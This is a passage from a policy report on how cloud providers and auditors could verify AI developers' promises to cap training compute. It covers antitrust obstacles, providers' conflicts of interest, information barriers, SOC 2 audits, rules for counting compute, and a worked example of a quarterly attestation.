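The neutral body would need staff who don't work for any developer, and rules against passing on what they see. The consent clause for A's records lets the auditor tell other parties how large any unexplained gap is, but an exact number of chip-hours could expose part of A's plans. It would be safer to report only whether the gap was large enough to hide a forbidden run.

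### Protection that companies could ask for

Companies that want more certainty than these designs offer could get it in four main ways. Antitrust agencies can publish guidance on which kinds of cooperation they would accept. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a specific plan, and the FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Congress can exempt some cooperation from antitrust law. It can also require developers to stop training under certain conditions. Felstead considers this last option the cleanest, because companies obeying a legal mandate aren't conspiring, but also the least likely to happen soon.

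Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes business review letters and advisory opinions as too slow for urgent safety work, since they often take months. The delay matters less for cloud attestation, because A and C could apply while still negotiating with B. The more serious limitation is that neither a letter nor guidance binds private plaintiffs or the states. A favorable letter from the Justice Department wouldn't have prevented the September lawsuit, because consumers brought it.

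The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. In February 2026 they asked for public comments on a replacement, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged them to include safe harbors for AI safety and cybersecurity. Just Security reported over the summer that the agencies had issued no guidance on AI security risks.

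The most important proposal in Congress is the Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced on July 23. It would let companies share information about listed AI security risks, which include loss of human control and AI that improves itself in dangerous ways. It would also let them agree to delay or limit training if they first sent the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the scope of the restriction. Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and solely to reduce those risks, and the Attorney General could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase them.

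The bill would suit sharing data through a neutral body much better than sending raw data to competitors. Its protection for sharing information doesn't cover prices or costs, which would rule out most invoices. Recipients would also need internal controls to prevent other uses of the information, and a company that builds rival models would find that hard to guarantee. B's usage records may not count as information about a security risk, so A and C might have to argue that verification is part of the agreed limit.

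Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators secured a narrow version of a similar exemption in the annual defense policy bill earlier in the year. It isn't clear whether the exemption survived the negotiations.

The administration has shown little enthusiasm for antitrust exemptions. In September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek them while lobbying for new regulations. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. By early December 2026, none of the four routes appears to have produced protection for an agreed training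 limit. An American exemption wouldn't bind the European Commission.

### How serious the barrier is

Just Security's contributors, who helped shape the Senate bill, regard antitrust law as a central obstacle to cooperation. They cite testimony from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. Meserole said antitrust concerns had kept members from even discussing how to counter foreign companies that copy their models' abilities. If lawyers object to that conversation, they will probably object more strongly to sharing records of a rival's training.

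Others think the companies exaggerate the problem. Altman answered Amodei's request for a waiver by saying that OpenAI didn't need one to begin safety work. Evan Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for cooperation than the debate suggests. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

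Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance or a business review letter would help. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another, citing *Professional Engineers*, doubted that agencies could lawfully weigh safety against lost competition.

The optimists are more convincing about safety research and joint testing than about limits on training, which directly restrict what companies make. With cloud attestation, the transfer of data looks like the easier problem, because a neutral body can keep nearly all of the data from competitors. The developers' promise to one another, which the data would be used to verify, is harder to defend under antitrust law. Each developer could instead announce its own limit and let an auditor check it, without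 promising anything to the others. That would remove the agreement that a Section 1 case requires, but only if the announcements were independent. The September plaintiffs call it a conspiracy when a company publicly offers to slow down if its competitors do the same and they publicly accept.

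## Where the providers' interests lie

Even if a cloud provider can lawfully report on a rival, the recipient still has to ask whether the provider has a reason to slant the report. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each have several conflicting reasons, because each competes with AI developers, owns shares in them and rents them chips.

### What each provider builds, owns and sells

Google trains the Gemini models and sells them to many of the businesses that Anthropic wants as customers for Claude. It also owns 13.4 percent of Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, values that stake at about $147 billion, at the $83 a share investors paid when Anthropic went public on November 19. Anthropic expects to spend $125 billion to $150 billion, on top of its minimum payments to Google, on capacity that uses Google's TPUs and is due for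 delivery between 2028 and 2031. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, notes that Google is one of several suppliers of that capacity.

Amazon sells its own Nova models and owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic, a stake worth about $161 billion at the same price. It also holds notes, which are loans that can convert into shares. Converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.6 percent, but a cap on Amazon's ownership limits how many can convert. In February 2026, Amazon also announced it would invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, which agreed to spend another $100 billion on AWS over eight years.

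Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, so the two companies can't use them to choose its directors. The shares still rise and fall in value with those of other shareholders.

Microsoft develops its own models under the name MAI. Under terms announced in October 2025, it held a stake of about 27 percent in OpenAI, worth about $135 billion at the time, and OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. OpenAI has raised more money since, which has probably reduced that percentage. Cape Fear Advisors calculate in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that about 81 percent of OpenAI's cost of revenue, the direct cost of serving its customers, went to Microsoft. Microsoft also has a smaller investment in Anthropic. The journalist 張 (2026) reports in *AI新創 Anthropic 陷入雲端多角戀？* that it agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion.

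| Provider | Own models | Stakes in rival developers | Developers' commitments to buy computing | Own AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini | Anthropic: 13.4% | Anthropic: at least $121.3 billion, 2026 to 2033 | TPU |
| Amazon | Nova | Anthropic: 14.6%, plus notes; OpenAI: up to $50 billion announced | Anthropic: at least $110.0 billion, 2026 to 2036; OpenAI: $100 billion added in 2026 | Trainium |
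| Microsoft | MAI | OpenAI: about 27% in October 2025; Anthropic: up to $5 billion agreed in 2025 | OpenAI: $250 billion added in 2025; Anthropic: at least $44.9 billion, 2026 to 2033 | Maia |

### Reasons to accuse and reasons to clear

As a competitor, B would gain if A fell under suspicion. A might have to stop a training run for weeks while it explained itself, and some of its customers might switch to B's models. If one developer's violation released everyone from the agreement, an accusation against A would also free B to start a larger run. B could also hold A back without an accusation by delivering chips late, and it could use A's records to guess when A's next model would appear.

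The same suspicion would hurt B as an investor and supplier, because its shares in A would lose value and A might rent less computing in the future. Providers also have a commercial reason to interpret any training limit loosely. Most of Anthropic's spending on computing goes to research and development, so a strict limit could reduce demand for the computing that providers sell.

B could serve either interest without lying. From the same bill, it could estimate that a run was below or above the limit, depending on how heavily it assumes the chips were used. It could assume low utilization to clear A or high utilization to accuse A, and it might be able to defend either choice.

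Companies can reach different figures for the same thing when they have room for judgment. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, found that on September 30 Amazon valued its Anthropic notes at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion. Cape Fear expects some difference between a lender's figure and a borrower's, but couldn't explain one of $15.7 billion. Such gaps are another reason for A and C to set the conversion from chip-hours in their agreement.

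### Google and Anthropic

Suppose Google and Anthropic have both promised to keep their training runs below 10²⁶ operations. Google detects a large job on TPUs that Anthropic rents, and it could be either a forbidden training run or an unusual kind of inference. Anthropic says it is inference. Google can accept that explanation or report a possible violation.

Whether Google gains or loses depends on how much of Anthropic's lost value moves to Google. If the report took $100 billion off Anthropic's market value, Google's stake in Anthropic would lose about $13.4 billion. Google would still gain overall if its own AI business gained more than that, or just over 13 percent of the lost value. That is plausible if customers leave Claude for Gemini, one of only a few close substitutes. It is much less plausible if investors conclude that the whole industry will grow more slowly, because then the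 lost value doesn't move to a competitor, and Google's own AI business may lose value as well.

Amazon would need to capture more because its notes gain and lose value much as shares do, which puts its break-even point closer to 24 percent than to 15. Nova is also probably a less obvious replacement for Claude than Gemini is. Amazon's interests therefore lean toward clearing Anthropic, while Google's could lean either way.

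Anthropic's rent gives Google less reason to protect the company than the size of the contract suggests. Anthropic owes the minimum payment even for idle capacity, so Google would still be entitled to that money if Anthropic stopped a training run because of Google's report. Google could lose spending above the minimum and any later contracts, and in an extreme case Anthropic might become unable to pay. Sean calculates that the minimum averages $16.5 billion a year, which Cape Fear Advisors put at about 4 percent of revenue at Alphabet, Google's parent.

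Anthropic may also want further financing from Google, which agreed in March 2026 to provide up to $20 billion through 2030. That amount fell by up to $10 billion when Google bought shares alongside the public offering. Google can defer part of the financing if Anthropic misses revenue targets, so an accusation that drove away Anthropic's customers could also delay that money.

Google earns a fee when its cloud customers buy Claude. When a customer switches from Claude to Gemini, Google loses that fee but keeps the whole price of the Gemini subscription, so the fee only slightly weakens Google's reason to compete.

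### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft's interests in OpenAI are more one-sided. The October 2025 terms give it rights to use OpenAI's models and products through 2032. If OpenAI secretly trained a model above the limit and Microsoft's records were ambiguous, Microsoft would have a financial reason to clear OpenAI, because it could then build the stronger model into its own products. Microsoft also owns around a quarter of OpenAI, which gives it another financial reason to do so.

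Those rights also mean that Microsoft has less to learn from OpenAI's usage records than Google has to learn from Anthropic's. During an earlier federal inquiry, The Information reported that Microsoft had access to GPT-4's weights, while Google and Amazon had no access to the weights of Anthropic's models. Microsoft would gain little from using network traffic to infer the size of a model it already has, although it could still learn about work that OpenAI hadn't yet shared.

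The relationship between Microsoft and OpenAI has become more competitive. Microsoft named OpenAI as a competitor in its 2024 annual report, and their 2025 terms allow Microsoft to pursue artificial general intelligence alone or with other partners. OpenAI has spread its work across Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon. As Microsoft's own models improve and its share of OpenAI's business shrinks, its reasons to protect OpenAI will weaken. An attestation scheme that lasted several years would have to allow for this change.

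Microsoft also hosts Anthropic, in which it has invested far less than in OpenAI. If it saw the same ambiguous pattern on machines rented by each developer, it would benefit financially from giving OpenAI the benefit of the doubt and questioning Anthropic. An auditor could look for this bias by comparing how Microsoft handled similar cases. The auditor could also remove customers' names from the records its analysts see, though a frontier developer's workload may be recognizable from its size alone.

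### Suppliers with no model to sell

Many cloud companies that don't build frontier models depend on A more heavily than the hyperscalers do, so C would not necessarily avoid conflicts of interest by turning to them. Cape Fear Advisors compared the average yearly value of Anthropic's commitments with each supplier's revenue. The commitments equaled 1.5 percent of revenue for Amazon and 2.1 percent for Microsoft, but 39 percent for Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, and about 2,300 percent for Nscale, a young cloud company. Nscale might not survive losing Anthropic's rent, a loss Amazon could absorb without much damage. Nscale also has no model of its own, so it would not gain as a competitor from Anthropic's trouble.

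Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, has a similar interest. Forlini reports that Broadcom may provide up to $42 billion in financing. Nvidia, whose keys sign the attestation reports from its chips, joined Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom and others in buying Anthropic shares in a $26 billion private sale at the time of the public offering.

Public filings are not a reliable way to find a cloud provider's financial ties to rival developers. Cape Fear Advisors counted 18 relationships between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts. Both sides named each other in only four, and neither named the other in two. Alphabet refers to its large customer as "a private company". The parties to an agreement would therefore have to require every witness to disclose its shares in the developers it reports on, and its loans and contracts with them.

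### Evidence that providers misuse what they know

Anthropic says in its final prospectus that its arrangements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft create conflicts of interest that are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". It warns that these companies can see its prices and commercial terms on the platforms they run, and that they may put their own computing needs first, or those of competitors in which they have invested. But companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and these warnings are evidence only that the suppliers could misuse their position, not that they have done so.

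dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (October 2026) comes closer to describing harm. It says that Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity from AWS, Google and Microsoft as they increasingly viewed it as a competitor. Rivalry may have played a part, but a general shortage of capacity is another possible explanation. Sean notes that Microsoft told investors that month that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was late.

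In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their partnerships. It used its power to study markets without accusing anyone of breaking the law. A year later its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a report on three partnerships involving more than $20 billion of investment. They found that the partnerships could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information unavailable to others. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said such partnerships could "reveal sensitive information that can undermine fair competition".

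That finding supports C's worry about access, but it doesn't establish that Google or Amazon used Anthropic's information to improve their own models. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) supported the report only in part, and Ferguson has since become chairman. Among law firms, Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC Report on AI Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement* predicted closer scrutiny of the sector, while Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) called the report's significance uncertain under the new administration.

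The best-known case about a platform using its customers' data to compete with them concerns Amazon's online store, where independent sellers trade alongside Amazon's own retail business. Anthropic is in a similar position because it runs its models on machines owned by a company that also sells models. The European Commission opened an investigation into Amazon in July 2019 and sent the company its preliminary findings in November 2020, according to its notice on the outcome, *Antitrust* (2022). The Commission alleged that Amazon used sellers' non-public data to benefit its own retail operations.

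In April 2020 The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon employees had used such data when developing products, although company policy prohibited using data on individual sellers. For example, employees had looked at supposedly aggregate figures for a car-trunk organizer, but one seller accounted for almost all the sales. Amazon said it prohibited this and opened an internal investigation.

The same problem could arise at a cloud company with only a few frontier customers. If Google's cloud division told Gemini's planners how many TPUs all outside AI developers had ordered, and Anthropic had ordered most of them, the total would reveal Anthropic's plans.

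Amazon settled the European case in December 2022 by promising not to use sellers' non-public data for its retail business. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Amazon commitments addressing allegation of non-public data usage by EU Commission* describes the promise as covering aggregate and individual data. The promise applied to employees and algorithms, according to RTTNews' *EC Accepts Amazon's Commitments On E-Commerce Marketplace* (2022). An independent trustee monitors compliance, sellers can complain through a central channel, and the Commission can fine Amazon up to 10 percent of its annual turnover for a breach. Because the case ended in commitments, the Commission never made a final finding that Amazon broke the law.

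The case is therefore stronger evidence about motive and method than about guilt. Many sellers are small and have little choice but to use Amazon's store, whereas Anthropic can move work to another provider and hire lawyers to negotiate its contract. But the case suggests that an internal policy may not be enough to protect data that employees elsewhere in the company want.

British and European authorities have also investigated cloud computing itself, mainly over the difficulty of changing providers. In July 2025, an inquiry group at the UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded that competition in cloud services wasn't working well. The group was concerned about issues including the fees providers charge for moving data out and the terms on which Microsoft licenses its software to customers of other clouds. It recommended that the authority consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic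 market status", which would let the authority impose conduct rules on them.

In November 2025, the European Commission began investigating whether AWS and Azure should count as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, and aimed to finish in about a year. The investigation didn't cover Google's cloud. The outcome matters to C because the act forbids gatekeepers from using the non-public data that business customers generate on their services to compete with those customers. A designated provider that gave A's usage records to its own model builders would face fines as well as a claim from A.

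### What the providers can say in reply

A provider has good answers to the charge that it would exploit a customer's records. It can point to rules that keep the records away from its model builders and to the contract, which lets the customer sue. AWS's standard terms cap its liability at 12 months of the customer's payments, which would be about $11 billion for Anthropic at the average rate of its minimum commitment. A negotiated contract might set a different limit.

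Anthropic can also leave its agreements with Amazon, Google or Microsoft if that supplier commits a serious breach and fails to correct it. If a false accusation or a leak counted as such a breach, Amazon could lose the rest of a $110 billion commitment.

Other customers would react too. At the end of September 2026, AWS had a backlog of about $578 billion in signed orders, and Sean calculates that Anthropic accounted for 19 percent of it. The remaining $468 billion or so came from customers who also trust Amazon with confidential information, including some that compete with it. Netflix, for example, has run its video service on AWS for years while Amazon sells Prime Video. Other competitors have been more wary. In 2017, Walmart reportedly told some technology suppliers not to run their services for it on AWS.

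These are strong reasons for B not to steal from A or invent a violation, especially if an auditor will compare B's statement with A's logs. They are weaker reasons not to take small advantages that leave no trace, such as delaying a price cut because someone has noticed that a customer is about to finish a large run.

They also do little to stop B from being too generous to A. A bank that stores its records with Amazon would have no reason to leave if Amazon gave Anthropic the benefit of the doubt. It may even prefer a provider that protects its customers. A won't sue B over a statement that clears A. To limit favoritism, C would need its own enforceable promise from B and an auditor who could reopen doubtful cases.

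### How an information barrier works

Banks developed information barriers because one department may be advising on a secret merger while another trades the same company's shares. A cloud provider could adapt the method to a customer's training records:

1. It lists the records that could help its model builders, including orders, delivery dates, support messages, power readings and network logs.
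2. It names the employees who need them, such as the engineers who run the customer's cluster, and gives nobody else access.
3. It stores the records in systems that log every search and download.
4. It requires written approval before anyone else sees a record, and a waiting period before an employee can move from the customer's team to the model team.
5. It has compliance staff review the logs and punish violations.

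An outsider can check much of this. With B's permission, an auditor could compare the access list with the company's staff directory, choose a hundred searches at random and ask why each was necessary, or try to open A's records from a model builder's account. The auditor could also plant a fictitious order in the restricted system and see whether the number turned up in the model team's plans. An accountant can certify some of the controls.

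Reading the written policy is much less useful. In 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued Virtu, which trades both for customers and for itself. The commission alleged that Virtu had assured customers it had information barriers, while nearly anyone at the company, including those who traded for Virtu itself, could open a database of customers' trades with a widely shared username and password. Virtu disputed the allegations. Customers couldn't have discovered such a weakness from Virtu's assurances alone.

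Even a thorough inspection can't cover conversations or what employees remember when they change jobs. Logs show that someone opened a record, but not how that person used the information. Senior managers are even harder to keep on one side of the barrier. When chips are scarce, someone at Google has to divide TPUs between Gemini and customers, and that person needs to know what Anthropic has ordered. The provider could limit how many people do this and record their decisions, but some would still need information from both sides.

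A barrier between the cloud business and the model builders also doesn't remove the provider's interest as an investor. An employee who never speaks to the Gemini team may still know that Google owns shares in Anthropic and hopes Anthropic will renew its contract. The staff who prepare the attestation would therefore need to be independent of the sales team and of whoever manages the investment, and their pay shouldn't depend on A's business or B's share price.

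## What independent audits of cloud providers can certify

Accountants already inspect access controls like the ones an information barrier needs. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all commission SOC 2 reports, in which an accountant assesses a service company's controls. Business customers often ask for one before trusting a supplier with their data. C could use B's report to judge how well B protects A's records. C would need a different kind of audit to learn whether A kept its promise, and nobody has yet agreed on the measurement rules for one.

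### How a SOC 2 engagement works

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, writes the criteria for SOC 2. If B commissioned a report on its cloud business, the work would go roughly as follows:

1. B's management describes the system, including its services, data centers, staff and controls. A control is a specific safeguard, such as a rule that a manager must approve an engineer's access to customer machines.
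2. B chooses the scope. It selects the services to include and which of five categories to cover: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Fitzgerald (2026), in *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, explains that only security is compulsory. The categories contain 61 criteria, 33 of them in security, and B designs its own controls to meet them.
3. Management signs an assertion that the controls work. In AWS's *System and Organization Controls 3 (SOC 3) Report* (2024), management confirmed "to the best of our knowledge and belief" that its controls were effective.
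4. An independent accountant tests the controls. A Type 1 report covers their design on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period, often a year.
5. The accountant lists exceptions, which are cases where a control failed, and management can respond to them in the report.
6. The accountant gives an opinion. A clean opinion means that the description is fair and the controls worked in all material respects. The accountant can also qualify the opinion, reject management's assertion, or decline to give an opinion for lack of evidence.
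7. B shares the report with customers and others who have a business need for it. According to AWS's *SOC*, readers must first sign a nondisclosure agreement. AWS publishes only a summary, known as a SOC 3 report.

When a control operates thousands of times a year, accountants usually test a sample of those occasions. If B's managers skipped the access approval 5 percent of the time, there would be a 28 percent chance that a sample of 25 contained no failures. Such sampling is designed to find repeated failures, and if one employee falsified one record out of 10,000, a sample of 25 would almost certainly miss it.

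An exception doesn't automatically prevent a favorable opinion, because the accountant may decide that another control made up for the failure. C would therefore need to read the exceptions as well as the opinion.

### What the hyperscalers' reports cover

All three companies issue Type 2 reports, but they choose different categories and timetables. The table draws on AWS's description, Google Cloud's *SOC 2* and Microsoft's *SOC 2 Type 2 overview*. Google Cloud's description doesn't specify its categories, so that entry comes from a public summary by Google (2019).

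| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | Security, availability, confidentiality, privacy | Security, availability, confidentiality (2019) | Security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality |
| Period covered | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| New report | Every 6 months | Every 3 months | Every 6 months |
| Time to publish | 9 to 10 weeks | About 8 weeks | About 6 weeks |

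These timetables are too slow for checking a promise about training. If A started a forbidden run on April 1, the first AWS report covering that date would appear in late November. Until then, customers would have only a bridge letter, in which management describes any important changes since the last audit. Google Cloud says its own management writes these letters, so they don't carry an auditor's opinion.

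AWS's audit reports cover 188 services, according to *Spring 2026 SOC 1, 2, and 3 reports are now available* (2026). The 2024 summary includes EC2, which rents out machines, but excludes the AI models that customers use through AWS's Bedrock service. It lists regions such as Ohio and Oregon instead of individual data centers, so C couldn't tell from it whether the audit covered a dedicated cluster. Google's list of audited services includes Compute Engine, which also rents out machines, and Cloud Billing.

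A clean audit report on cloud provider B doesn't show what its rival A ran on B's servers. The auditor tests whether B kept its own commitments. B's controls could work perfectly while A trained a model ten times the agreed size, and the auditor wouldn't report that run as an exception. Good confidentiality controls would even make it less likely that B's staff had looked at A's work.

The report is more useful for judging B's records. Security tests can show whether B restricts access to A's invoices and network logs, which bears on whether B's model builders could read them or anyone could alter them. Processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately, comes closest to testing B's meters. Azure's report covers it, but AWS's doesn't.

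B could also add its own criteria to the audit. Microsoft already combines its SOC 2 audit with tests against a German government catalogue and a list of controls from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. B could similarly ask its accountant to test how it counts chip-hours. C would then have better reason to trust the meter, although the report still wouldn't contain A's reading.

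The AICPA is revising the SOC 2 criteria, but none of the AI topics in its October draft concerns how much computing a customer used. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) lists those topics, which include model monitoring, training data and attempts to manipulate a model through its prompts. The AICPA will accept comments until January 15, 2027, so there is still time to propose a criterion for metering. If it adopts the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after December 31, 2027. *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports a separate proposal to change the rules for management's description of its system.

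### Examination, review or agreed-upon procedures

A SOC 2 engagement is an examination, one of three services that accountants could offer A and C.

| Service | What the accountant does | What the accountant reports | Use for compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination | Tests records, inspects sites and recalculates figures | An opinion on whether the claim is right in all material respects | Could support "no run above X" once the parties agree on measurement rules |
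| Review | Mainly questions management and checks whether figures look plausible | Whether anything came to light that would require a material change to the claim | Too weak if someone is trying to deceive |
| Agreed-upon procedures | Carries out a list of steps that the client has accepted | What each step found, with no opinion | Could support totals and comparisons of records now |

A review would be the cheapest way to get an accountant's conclusion, but a developer hiding a run would have plausible answers ready for the accountant's questions. Current US standards also prohibit reviews of whether a company complied with a contract, though they allow examinations of it.

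An examination requires criteria precise enough that two competent people would reach similar results. Lawyers and engineers could argue at length about whether "a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP" includes failed attempts or the compute used to generate the training data. Until A and C settle such points, agreed-upon procedures are the more realistic choice. The accountant would report the totals from B's invoices and A's log, and a neutral body would decide what any difference meant.

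Sustainability reporting offers a precedent for writing new criteria. A company estimates its carbon emissions from meters, bills and conversion factors, much as a developer would estimate its operations. Accounting Today's *AICPA proposes changes to sustainability attestation standards* describes proposed sections for examinations and reviews of such information. A and C wouldn't have to wait for a similar standard on compute, because accountants can use criteria the parties write themselves, as long as the accountants restrict the report to readers who have those criteria.

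### Rules for counting a run

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* is a good starting point for those criteria, although it is written for regulators. It focuses on the risk that developers will not count work that made a model better. One example is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. According to the paper, DeepSeek's widely quoted $6 million budget for its V3 model omitted the cost of training R1, a stronger model that V3 partly learned from.

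Suppose A trains a teacher model with 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations and then uses 0.4 × 10²⁶ to train a student on its outputs. Each run is below the limit, but together they took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to produce the student. According to *Practical Principles*, 2024 guidance from the Frontier Model Forum would leave the teacher out, while the European Commission's 2025 draft guidelines would count it. *Practical Principles* also criticizes earlier guidance for excluding repeated calculations and abandoned branches of a project. Counting the whole project closes these gaps but makes B a less useful witness, because only A's files show that the student learned from the teacher.

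The paper would not count models that anyone can download for free, since they give every developer the same head start. Regulators might still count a model that the developer itself had released within the previous six months, because the developer could otherwise publish a half-trained model and restart the count from zero.

The paper also proposes exempting work that only reduces risks to society, so that a compute threshold doesn't discourage safety work. The exemption would require a written justification that an auditor could check. For a limit on run size, counting everything and setting the limit slightly higher would be simpler, because the auditor wouldn't have to judge the purpose of each job.

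For each stage of data preparation, training or testing, A would have to report the purpose, the calculation, the final figure and the evidence for any estimate or exemption. Some estimates are unavoidable. If A buys training data generated by another company's model, it may not know how much compute that took. The auditor can still see what A paid, which is one reason *Practical Principles* recommends separate thresholds for cost and compute.

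### A model attestation for one quarter

Suppose C wants B to state "no customer run above 10²⁶ FLOP this quarter" and an accountant to examine the statement. This wording leaves a loophole, because a single run could use 0.6 × 10²⁶ operations in September and the same amount in October without exceeding the limit in either quarter. B should therefore count each run's operations from its first day. The statement should also treat a customer and its affiliates as one customer, and make clear that it covers only machines that B supplies.

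The auditor would begin with the chip inventory, since every later test would miss a run on unlisted chips. *The AI boom's missing balance-sheet question*, a guest column in SiliconANGLE (November 2026), distinguishes several stages of data center capacity, from power a customer has requested to power it uses, and points out that each needs its own records. Chips also need separate records for each stage. The auditor would compare the manufacturer's shipments with B's register by serial number, then account for chips B had stored, scrapped or resold.

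Next, the auditor would visit the data centers, choose racks at random from the floor and look them up in the register. Starting from the register would miss hidden racks, because they aren't in it. Suppose B lists a million H100s but has another 32,000, enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. A check of 100 racks would miss them all about 4 percent of the time, and a check of 200 about 0.2 percent. Those odds hold only if the auditor knows about every building, so the auditor would also need B's property records and electricity accounts.

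The auditor would then use B's invoices to rule out most customers. To use 14 million H100 chip-hours, the minimum for such a run, a customer would have to rent about 6,500 H100s for a full 90-day quarter, and only a few are likely to rent that many. For runs that began in an earlier quarter, the auditor would use the customer's total since that quarter began. The minimum would be lower for some newer chips, which can also use 4-bit arithmetic.

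A is one of the customers that remain. The auditor would compare four sets of records on its 200,000 H100s:

| Record | Reading for the quarter | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| B's allocation system | 432 million chip-hours | Every chip reserved for A |
| B's invoices | 429 million chip-hours | B credited 3 million for broken machines |
| A's log | 427 million chip-hours | 2 million unexplained |
| Power meters on the racks | Consistent with A's log | A reported 30 million chip-hours as idle |

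The power reading tests whether the chips reported as idle were idle. Thirty million chip-hours is about 14,000 chips for the whole quarter. If a working chip drew 500 watts more than an idle one, a secret job on all of them would add 7 megawatts. Meters on individual racks would show that clearly. A meter for the whole building might not, since the power needed for cooling also varies.

The agreement should set the error tolerance in chip-hours, not as a percentage. Financial auditors often treat an error of around 5 percent of profit as material, but 5 percent of A's chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden run. A limit of 7 million chip-hours, half the minimum for such a run, would leave some room for errors in the inventory. The 2 million unexplained hours in the example are well within that limit.

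The auditor would still have to find out what the other 427 million chip-hours were for. Suppose B's network records show that, apart from the idle chips, 265 million went to groups of chips that each used less than 14 million. The auditor would check a sample of these against A's logs, in case A had divided one run into several jobs and carried the weights from each to the next. That leaves three large groups:

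- The first used 60 million chip-hours, and A says it served customers. The auditor would compare A's sales records with the amount of text the machines produced, and check B's telemetry for signs of training.
- The second used 27 million chip-hours to pretrain a new model. At 40 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, that is about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.
- The third used 45 million chip-hours for reinforcement learning, or about 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations on the same assumptions.

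Whether A broke its promise depends on which model the third group was refining. If it was the new one, the two stages add up to 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the limit. If it was a model that A had pretrained in the spring with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the total is 8.4 × 10²⁵ and A complied. A's logs should record which weights the job loaded at the start.

The number format also matters. If the third group used 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilization, it performed twice as many operations and exceeded the limit by itself. The auditor would need A's code or signed reports from the chips to determine the format, and measurements to support the 40 percent figure.

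The auditor would therefore need access to both companies. B would have to provide its billing, allocation, network and power records and allow unannounced site visits. A would have to share its job logs, code settings and relevant sales records. Either company could require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and take away only totals.

Existing guidance covers part of B's side. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) recommends that auditors check whether a provider has verifiable metrics on matters such as resource allocation, and whether it can see automatic responses to unusual resource use by a customer. B could adapt such a response to notify the auditor when a connected group passes 7 million chip-hours. The guidelines call for independent assessments at least once a year and after significant changes,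 which would be too infrequent for this purpose.

If the tests went well, the accountant's report might read:

> We examined B's statement that, between July 1 and September 30, no customer's training run passed 10²⁶ operations on machines supplied by B, counting each run from its first day. We applied the measurement rules in the agreement and treated 7 million unexplained H100 chip-hours for any customer as material. In our opinion, the statement is fair in all material respects. We did not examine B's own training or any computing that customers own or obtain elsewhere.

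If A refused to open its logs, the auditor couldn't honestly sign this and would have to report that the evidence was missing. B could vouch only for the totals.

A quarterly opinion would also arrive late, because A could finish a forbidden run before the auditor started work. A and C could therefore have the auditor carry out a short list of agreed procedures every two weeks, such as comparing invoices with A's log, and give a full opinion each quarter.

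### How compliance audits have failed

In *Delve* (March 2026), the anonymous writer DeepDelver accused the startup Delve, whose software helped companies get SOC 2 reports quickly, of faking compliance for its customers. The writer alleged that Delve invented evidence, wrote the auditors' conclusions and used accounting firms that approved reports without proper checks. *The Delve Scandal*, by Captain Compliance, another compliance vendor, describes an analysis of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports that allegedly contained conclusions written in advance.

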